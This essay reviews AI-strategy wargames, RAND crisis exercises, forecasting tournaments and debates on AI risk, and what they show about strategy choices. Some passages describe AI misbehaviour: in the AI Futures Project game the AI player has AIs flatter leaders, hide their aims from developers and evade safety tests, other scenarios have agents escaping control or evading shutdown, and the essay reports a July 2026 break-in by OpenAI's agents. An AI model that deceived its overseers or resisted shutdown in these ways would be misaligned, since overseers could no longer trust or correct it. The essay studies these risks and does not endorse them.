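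When a team deploys the most advanced AI, another roll decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy at the end, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system spoils the outcome for everyone.

### What happened in 43 games

The paper covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. The companies usually raced each other. Although they told governments that safety was vital, they often neglected it until the last turns. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. When one side was close to winning, the other often attacked, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly to gain computing power. Disruption to chip supplies slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

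Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer to "the few games" in which they did, without giving a number. Even in those games, at least one party usually defected. The facilitator privately asked each signatory whether it was complying, and made cheating easier if the teams had put little work into verification.

Agreements that teams rushed to make at the end of a game usually failed. Games were most likely to end well when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and then signed a treaty with strict verification. Companies mostly cooperated when a government took charge, through nationalisation in China or a public-private partnership in the United States.

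Pausing before AGI also tended to improve the ending, although the facilitators thought this kind of caution might be less realistic. In almost every game, when a team was ready to deploy its system, the facilitator explicitly offered it the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. This is probably the most informative result in the paper, because many of the players already worried about AI safety and should have been more inclined to wait. However, they were near the end of an afternoon's game and may have wanted to see how the dice roll turned out.

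These results favour a verified slowdown that starts early and count against racing. They are mixed on deterrence by sabotage. Teams that fell behind often attacked, as expected under that strategy, but the leaders generally kept going instead of holding back. The format may exaggerate this, since players know the session is about to end and they don't have to live with the consequences.

### How far to trust the patterns

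The evidence is mostly what three facilitators remember. They filled in a form after 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of them. For the paper, each facilitator reread notes on their own games and listed insights separately, and a fourth author, who had run none of the games, helped them group the lists. Words such as "often" and "usually" are therefore impressions rather than counts, and a reader can't tell whether defection wrecked three agreements out of four or eight out of ten.

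The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they compared notes throughout. They acknowledge this and say they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Because players can try almost anything, whether a move works often depends on the facilitator's own view of the world.

The players were not typical either. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in AI risk, and the other groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. More than half of them came from universities, student societies and training courses, seven from think tanks and other nonprofits, and four from AI companies. The breakdown has no category for governments. About half the games took place in Britain and none in China.

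In these games, China reportedly tends to behave more consistently than the United States and to take AI safety at least as seriously. The players were mainly American and European, and the facilitators noticed that many of them felt less comfortable playing China. The pattern may therefore mainly show how Westerners interested in AI safety imagine a sensible Chinese government.

Several other patterns follow closely from the rules.

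| Reported pattern | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond to AI's harms too late | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily | An American attempt has to survive extra checks, for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge |
| American policy is unstable | Dice can replace the president every four years |
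| Races end badly | Every team that deploys makes a separate safety roll, and one failure is enough |

The last rule has a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is then 80 per cent if one team deploys, 64 per cent if two do and 51 per cent if three do, even if no team cuts corners. These figures assume that one company's success at alignment is independent of another's, which is a disputed technical point that no player can influence. If alignment is easy for everybody or hard for everybody, the systems will tend to succeed or fail together, and a second one adds much less danger.

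A pattern that comes from a game's rule adds no evidence that the rule is true. The designers may well be right about all four rules. Congress would resist nationalising Microsoft, for example, and a game that ignored this would be worse. But Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the companies' race and the attacks by losing governments under the label "What they found", so readers could easily mistake them for discoveries about real companies and governments.

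The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they had admitted "to our chagrin" that the faster pace was more accurate than the one they had expected.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's exercises are much simpler. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing the president's senior national security advisers, and need no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The crisis then gets worse, and they discuss it again. There is no opposing team, so the only surprises from China or an AI company are those the designers wrote in advance.

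This makes the exercises easy to repeat. When the first report came out in October 2025, Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. The number of runs is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The reports focus on the information players needed, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wished somebody had written.

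*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players often recommended increasing investment, loosening energy regulation and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data, which are the kinds of measures a racing strategy needs.

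The players disagreed on the larger choice. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Opinions also depended on whether a player expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting lead.

The exercise identified the crux but gave players no new evidence about it, so their recommendations followed from what they already believed. It therefore favours neither racing nor cooperation. Its most useful finding, which applies to both strategies, is that the players wanted the government to be able to check any claim to have built AGI.

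**Robot Insurgency.** In this scenario, a cyberattack seizes control of vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario.

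In the first turn, the players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if they blamed AI agents, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A president would struggle to do both, and choosing wrongly could start a war with the country whose help the United States most needed. Players in all four runs said dealing with the agents would require international cooperation, including with China, and they suggested setting up a back channel to Beijing beforehand. They also wanted ways to shut down selected machines, and backups for services such as finance and health care.

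These requests support limited international cooperation and some of the defences Buterin recommends, but they don't show how likely such an attack is. RAND's team chose to "lean into" loss of control because the danger could be very large, while conceding that nobody knows what form it would take.

The four runs also do not show what governments as a whole would want. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the last run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations.

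The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembled this scenario, though it did far less damage. RAND had nine scenarios, so at least one was fairly likely to match some later event. The players had been most troubled by not knowing who was behind the attack, but in the real case OpenAI told the public that its agents were responsible.

**Viral Uplift** was the largest of these series of security exercises, with 119 participants over ten runs. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

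That result supports defensive acceleration, at least in that the players preferred one of its technologies. It does not answer the MIRI researchers' objection that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. The players debated whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. A government would learn more about the first debate from laboratory tests of how quickly a surveillance system can detect an unfamiliar virus than from ten more exercises.

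RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran three sessions in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers, with 15 to 20 officials in each. In the scenario, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so taking action means admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run.

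The officials spent time arguing about whether they were facing a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also wanted their own experts to evaluate AI models, because they had been relying on the developer's account of its product. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. These results support better cyber defence and some permanent international arrangements, but do not favour any particular pace of AI development. The second turn poses a problem for strategies that depend on controlling a few companies, including a halt, because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

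The series has also covered the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly all of them warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. This adds to the possible harms of moving fast, but the games did not compare a fast plan with a slow one.

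### A cautious America and a cautious China

Unlike the other games, the AI Futures Project's exercise has someone play the AIs. This player first draws the AIs' goals from a range that includes harmless, dangerous and mixed ones. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll determines whether an AI is safe, whereas here the player can have a dangerous AI flatter a president, hide its aims from its developers and wait. Other players represent the American and Chinese governments, the leading companies, Europe and people working on AI safety.

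One participant played two runs with nearly opposite assumptions. In the first, which resembled the plan in *AI 2040*, the American leadership was much more capable and more worried about AI than the players expected it to be in reality, and it led an international agreement to pause. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the second run, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious and capable one. It was unwilling to accept either a serious risk of extinction or American dominance through AI. The other governments and the companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

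The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI, so China has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the deal, it has little to offer a country that is ahead and not very worried. In the second run, China couldn't even win over Brazil, a trading partner that was afraid to oppose Washington.

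Persuasion by AIs also did a lot of damage. Once AIs were capable enough, every important leader needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited any conflict between people. American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The participant was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. At one point missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the computing power that remained.

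Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more boldly. He agreed that its position was difficult, but he wanted to try again with a China that pushed hard for a deal from the start. This was harder because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. A Chinese government that had spent five years building support for a treaty might have done better, but the game could not test this.

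Each run shows that a particular chain of events was possible with those rules and players. The first suggests that a pause can succeed if Washington wants one and manages it well, but it doesn't address how to get such a government. The second gives a specific reason to doubt that Chinese caution would be enough.

Too much may have changed between the two games to treat them as an experiment. The players, the goals the AI player drew and luck could all have affected the result. If each game had been a coin toss, there would still have been a one in four chance of a human win in the first and an AI win in the second. Even if a cautious Washington raised the humans' chance of winning from 20 to 80 per cent, the organisers would need about a dozen games of each version to have a good chance of demonstrating the effect, and they would have to keep everything else as constant as they could.

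### What the designers settle before play

All these games are about decisions under uncertainty, but their designers have to remove some of that uncertainty before play can start. The assumptions they choose favor some strategies and exclude others.

| Game | Settled before anyone plays | Effect on the rival strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Each deployed system is a separate danger | Racing looks worse |
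| Two Moonshots | China has decided to sprint for AGI | Racing looks more necessary |
| Robot Insurgency | AI agents have escaped human control | Cooperation with China looks more urgent |
| Viral Uplift | The virus is already spreading | Detection and response look better than prevention |
| European exercises | Criminals are already misusing a model the state supports | Emergency powers look better than slower rule-making |
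| "Optimal China" | Superintelligence is about nine months away | Slow trust-building and new defences have little time to work |

RAND's whole series also assumes that the United States is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, and will more probably respond to one crisis after another. This is a reasonable reading of American politics, but it means that most exercises start after prevention has failed, and players spend their two hours on emergency measures. A supporter of a halt could fairly object that these exercises don't test whether a halt or a verified slowdown would have prevented the crisis.

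Robot Insurgency also produced a list of seven main capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, but nobody had to give up one to get another. RAND intends to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If it ran enough games with and without that capability, it could learn whether players with better information make better decisions, which would be more useful than another request for better information.

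Most of the people who design and play these games already take extreme risks from AI seriously. The donors who supported Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on AI risk, although RAND states that donors do not influence its findings. People who think AGI is decades away have little reason to spend an afternoon on a game in which it arrives next year. Their absence is a bigger problem when a game is used to judge whether an emergency is likely than when it is used to find gaps in an emergency plan.

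"Optimal China" also assumed that computing power would be concentrated. The game included many small groups of AIs, but the five largest groups controlled around 90 per cent of the world's computing power. Some people expect future AIs to have thousands of different goals, because each user will give them different instructions. If computing power had been spread more evenly, the AIs might have spent more of the game obstructing one another.

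None of these games is a competing-team exercise. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese team argues for China's interests and can change its strategy every turn. In RAND's exercises, everyone sits on the same committee, and a player might argue for a treaty early on and drop it when the topic changes. Nobody has to defend one strategy, whether a halt, a race or a programme of defences, from beginning to end, or answer another team that has spent weeks looking for that strategy's weaknesses. The games can show how a strategy might run into trouble, but seldom whether its best advocates could fix it.

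### Evidence that anyone changed course

The clearest change of mind on record is among the facilitators of Intelligence Rising. After years of running the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had become much more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China winning the race, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They attribute both changes to the game, but they had watched far more games than any player, and the world was also changing during those years.

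They also think that players' beliefs can change a great deal, for example about whether AI could transform society within their lifetimes. This impression comes from conversations during and just after games, and they left proper measurement to a separate study with surveys and interviews. Such a study would be more convincing if players answered the same questions before the game and again six months later, since the effect of a vivid game can wear off after a week.

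There is less evidence of effects on governments. The Robot Insurgency report records no change in policy, and the next steps it lists are further exercises. Nothing on the public record links the exercise to the dialogue on AI between the United States and China, although that dialogue is close to what the exercise's players asked for. The break-in of July 2026 gave both governments a more obvious reason to talk.

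AI companies have taken up the format themselves. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that they were preparing for the aftermath of a major AI disaster. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) reports that the companies think a cyberattack is the most likely cause, expect it within six to 12 months, and are hurrying to educate members of Congress. This shows that executives find such exercises worth their time, but not that any company changed how fast it develops AI.

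Lawson thinks the exercises could do harm. He argues that for thirty years, cyber security experts have treated a catastrophe as inevitable, assumed that the public will panic, and expected Washington to act only afterwards or out of fear of the scenario. Journalists, he says, then treat the experts' concern as evidence of the threat. He is right that a scenario is not evidence of its own likelihood, and a congressman who has just sat through an exercise may forget this. His criticism applies less to the specific gaps that exercises expose. If no official knows which power stations to disconnect first, that is a problem whether the attack comes from an AI, a foreign army or a teenage hacker.

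No government or AI company is publicly known to have changed its overall AI strategy because of one of these games. Most of the games are recent, and smaller effects may take time to appear. The European exercises are the best place to look for these effects, because the players were senior officials and several of their requests are easy to check. By the summer of 2027, RAND could find out whether Germany, the Netherlands and France have agreed on thresholds for an AI emergency and hired people who can evaluate a model without relying on its developer.

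## Adversarial collaboration, forecasting tournaments and debates on AI

Adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together, requires each side to state beforehand what result would count against its own view, which nobody had to do in the games about AI. Researchers have used this method, along with forecasting tournaments and public debates, to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger from AI. Most participants came to understand more clearly what divides them but kept much the same opinions.

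### Kahneman's rules and a test on consciousness

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the way academics argue in print, with a critique, a reply and a rejoinder in which nobody admits an error. In 2001 he, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published a protocol for doing better. In outline:

1. A critic who wants to attack a finding first offers its author a joint study. If the dispute is deep, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
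2. Each side writes down which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter keeps the record.
3. Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose another, because people often discover what was wrong with an experiment only after seeing a result they dislike.
4. They publish together. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other walks out.

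Kahneman and Hertwig tried adversarial collaboration, with Mellers as arbiter, on a dispute about a common error in judging probabilities. After several experiments they still disagreed about what the results meant.

The Cogitate consortium later used the same approach to test two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are bound together, and supporters expect its source to be mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped to design the experiments and registered in advance their predictions and how they would interpret each outcome. Researchers with no stake in either theory then recorded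 the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that each side got some predictions right and an important one wrong. Supporters of integrated information theory had expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but these areas did not stay synchronised. Workspace theorists had expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find one. In a press release, *Rethinking Consciousness* (idw, 2025), the institute that led the work said the results challenged core assumptions of both theories.

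Neither camp gave up its theory. In the paper's supplement, the integrated information theorists wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim, but accepted that one of their three predictions had failed. Relations between researchers in the field had already soured. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that in 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

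The exercise was still useful to everyone else. A graduate student choosing a theory to work on can now look up which predictions failed, and the theorists can't deny making them.

Consciousness researchers have also found a limit to the method. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a sister project, explains that a test needs a prediction from every side, so opponents may settle on a question that is peripheral to all their theories. Disputes about AI have the same problem. A supporter of a halt and a supporter of racing could easily agree to bet on next year's benchmark scores, even though neither chose a strategy because of those scores.

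Even people who volunteer for adversarial collaboration change their minds fairly rarely. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About a third reported changing their beliefs, a quarter reported no change, and most of the rest gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most thought the work was harder than on an ordinary project but the results were better. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

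### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters had done unusually well in earlier prediction contests, mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within a year or two. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the experts and superforecasters as two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future.

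The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, each mixed team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

The organisers wanted participants to persuade each other as well as forecast accurately, so they offered rewards for arguments that helped others forecast better. They could pay for accuracy on questions that would be resolved early. For questions about 2100, they based rewards partly on how well participants predicted other forecasters' answers. This gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it measures how well they predict their peers rather than the future.

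| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

These forecasts came after months of discussion, in which neither group changed the other's views much. The experts gave higher figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, but the gap was widest on AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

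Readers suggested several explanations. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen other topics was not enough. Others complained that the teams lost energy as the tournament went on, or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. FRI designed its next study partly to test these explanations.

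### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

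Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. Before looking for cruxes, each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. FRI also gave the sceptics essays on AI risk and arranged sessions with specialists, so it is hard to argue that they had not heard the case for concern.

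The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The discussions explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other's own members did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, although a few participants still thought the other side had missed the point.

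The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which events would settle by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person must believe if it did not happen. These are the median answers for some of the events:

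| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
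| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Countries enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The first event did most to bring the two sides together, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues show the calculation for a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, who started 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake only to 0.22, which would leave them about 30 points apart. If evaluators found nothing by 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake and Yael together put the chance of a positive finding at about 22 per cent, so the expected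 gap is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6

That is about one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35 per cent of the disagreement, mainly because the concerned would worry less if nothing happened rather than because bad news would persuade the sceptics.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 nearly matched another of the study's events, in which a developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power. The study lists hacking as power-seeking behaviour, but pausing training is not the same as disabling a system. If the break-in counts, participants' earlier answers imply that the median concerned participant would now be at 30 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.2 per cent. Both would be more worried, but further apart in percentage points. FRI could learn a good deal by asking the same 22 people again.

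Each group would change its view most if people like its own members changed theirs. The sceptics' most informative question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about alignment researchers. A change of mind among alignment researchers would not shift the median sceptic's view at all. A government that hopes to settle the argument with a report from respected experts should therefore first find out which experts each side respects.

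Differences in how people reason seemed to matter more than any single fact. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so they multiplied several modest probabilities and got a tiny chance of extinction. The concerned group applied the same reasoning to survival, which they thought would require many things to go right. Each side treated a different outcome as normal and asked the other for extraordinary evidence.

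The sceptics and the concerned agreed more about the distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, at 30 per cent, and the concerned put it at 40. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic expected this by 2450, and someone with that forecast will see less need for an emergency treaty.

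The conditional forecasts are fragile. One question asked for the risk after two separate incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median answer was 37 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour. The second figure is lower than their forecast without any incidents, perhaps because they had started thinking about how governments would react. A planner would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two answers.

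### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on these questions and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the other group.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
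|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

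These four results favour the experts, who gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. All four reflect language models improving faster than expected, so the true figure may not be far above the ratio for a single result.

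The experts' advantage also disappears when the other subjects are included. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assume nothing will change or extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

FRI also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimate of the danger by 2100. A government therefore can't use the early results to decide which camp to trust about extinction. Faster progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that very capable AI is a long way off. But they already thought such AI very likely by 2100 and still put the risk near zero, because they doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to.

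The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), repeated a question from the first, held in summer 2025. Repeating a question detects changes of mind better than asking people how they would react to an imaginary event. In the 2023 study, for example, concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered those forecasts because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

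### Common ground between two camps

Two rival accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

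Members of the two camps attended a two-day workshop that July and tried to find something in the near future that they strongly disagreed about, but to their surprise they could not. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement, which the others rewrote until they felt it represented their views. Asterisk published the statement in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It lists 11 points of agreement.

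| Subject | What both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, able to do virtually everything people can | It would not be a normal technology if it came within a decade, and it will probably not come before 2029 | Whether companies can build it by automating their research, or only through slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about AI's ability to do real jobs |
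| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other controls would still work on AI much more capable than people |
| AI that improves itself | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether progress could become that rapid |

They also agreed that companies should disclose their safety measures and allow independent audits, that governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that nobody should give today's AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

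Some of the statement's shared forecasts were too cautious. One was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI was already producing original results in mathematics by 2026.

The statement makes it harder for a politician to refuse every safety measure on the grounds that experts disagree. But its policies would fit almost any of the six strategies, since a government could require audits while racing or while preparing a halt. The exception is its warning about secret progress, which counts against a version of racing in which a national project hides its work from the public as well as from China.

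Agreement about the next few years also makes the larger dispute harder to settle. If both camps expect roughly the same events until 2029, those events can't show which is right, and by the time their predictions diverge it may be late to change course. The authors recognised this problem and were working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures earlier.

The two sides have kept arguing elsewhere. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputes six of its opponents' claims, including that society will adopt advanced AI slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground is hard to find because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise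 traces disputes about existential risk mainly to different beliefs about cause and effect, and less to different facts or values.

RAND has looked for common ground among strategies rather than among forecasts. Predd, Baker and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, and that each depends on the other. One is a society in which people live alongside AI and still make meaningful choices. The other is a security arrangement that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build such a society.

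Most of the camps could accept these aims, but they would disagree about how to achieve them. Supporters of racing would expect an American lead to bring stability, while supporters of a verified slowdown would rely on inspections. Supporters of a halt might object to the first aim, because they doubt that people could live alongside superintelligence. Competing teams could use RAND's framework as a shared standard for judging their plans, but it does not establish which plan is best.

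### Debates in front of an audience

Formal debates take an evening instead of eight weeks, but they measure persuasion more than truth. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67 to 64 per cent. LeCun and Mitchell won under the usual rule, which gives victory to the side that gains support, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

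An event at Harvard in March 2026 moved people the other way. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a short talk on the danger of superintelligence, then answered objections from a moderator, Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

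Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and people who attend a lecture on extinction are not a typical audience. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts fits FRI's results, in which people who had already thought hard about AI barely changed their views. It also suggests that a president who is new to the subject might be much easier to persuade than the advisers.

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes the closest of these events to a test of strategy, a closed-door debate between two teams of Harvard students. They debated whether current US strategy, as set out in four government documents, is sufficient to protect national security. The team defending the strategy argued that falling behind is the greatest danger, so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Its opponents replied that winning a race is not a strategy,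 and that energy and computing power might not keep up.

The teams did not agree, but the debate produced some specific criticisms. The national action plan consists mainly of recommendations, whereas the Pentagon's memorandum assigns tasks to named offices. A later president could also drop much of the plan unless Congress passes laws. These gaps should matter equally to supporters and opponents of racing. However, the second team did not have to defend an alternative, such as a treaty or a slowdown, so the debate was closer to devil's advocacy than to a contest between plans.

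### From estimates of risk to choices between plans

Most of this work measures how dangerous people think AI is, which matters for strategy but does not determine it. One of FRI's sceptics wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity is 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

Suppose that a verified slowdown would halve the risk of an existential catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people now alive. At the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent, the slowdown would save 800 million lives on average. At the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, it would save 4.8 million, which most governments would still consider worth a great deal. The two groups could therefore support the same treaty while disagreeing about the risk by a factor of more than 150. Two people who both put the risk at 20 per cent could also disagree about the treaty, if one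 thinks it would halve the risk and the other thinks China would cheat.

FRI's question about an international pause comes closest to testing a plan. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 9 per cent if countries enforced a pause and about 22 per cent if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading this difference as strong support for a pause. Most participants seem to have treated each event as evidence about the world, and great powers that can enforce a pause are already cooperating and taking the danger seriously, so the pause itself might account for only part of the difference.

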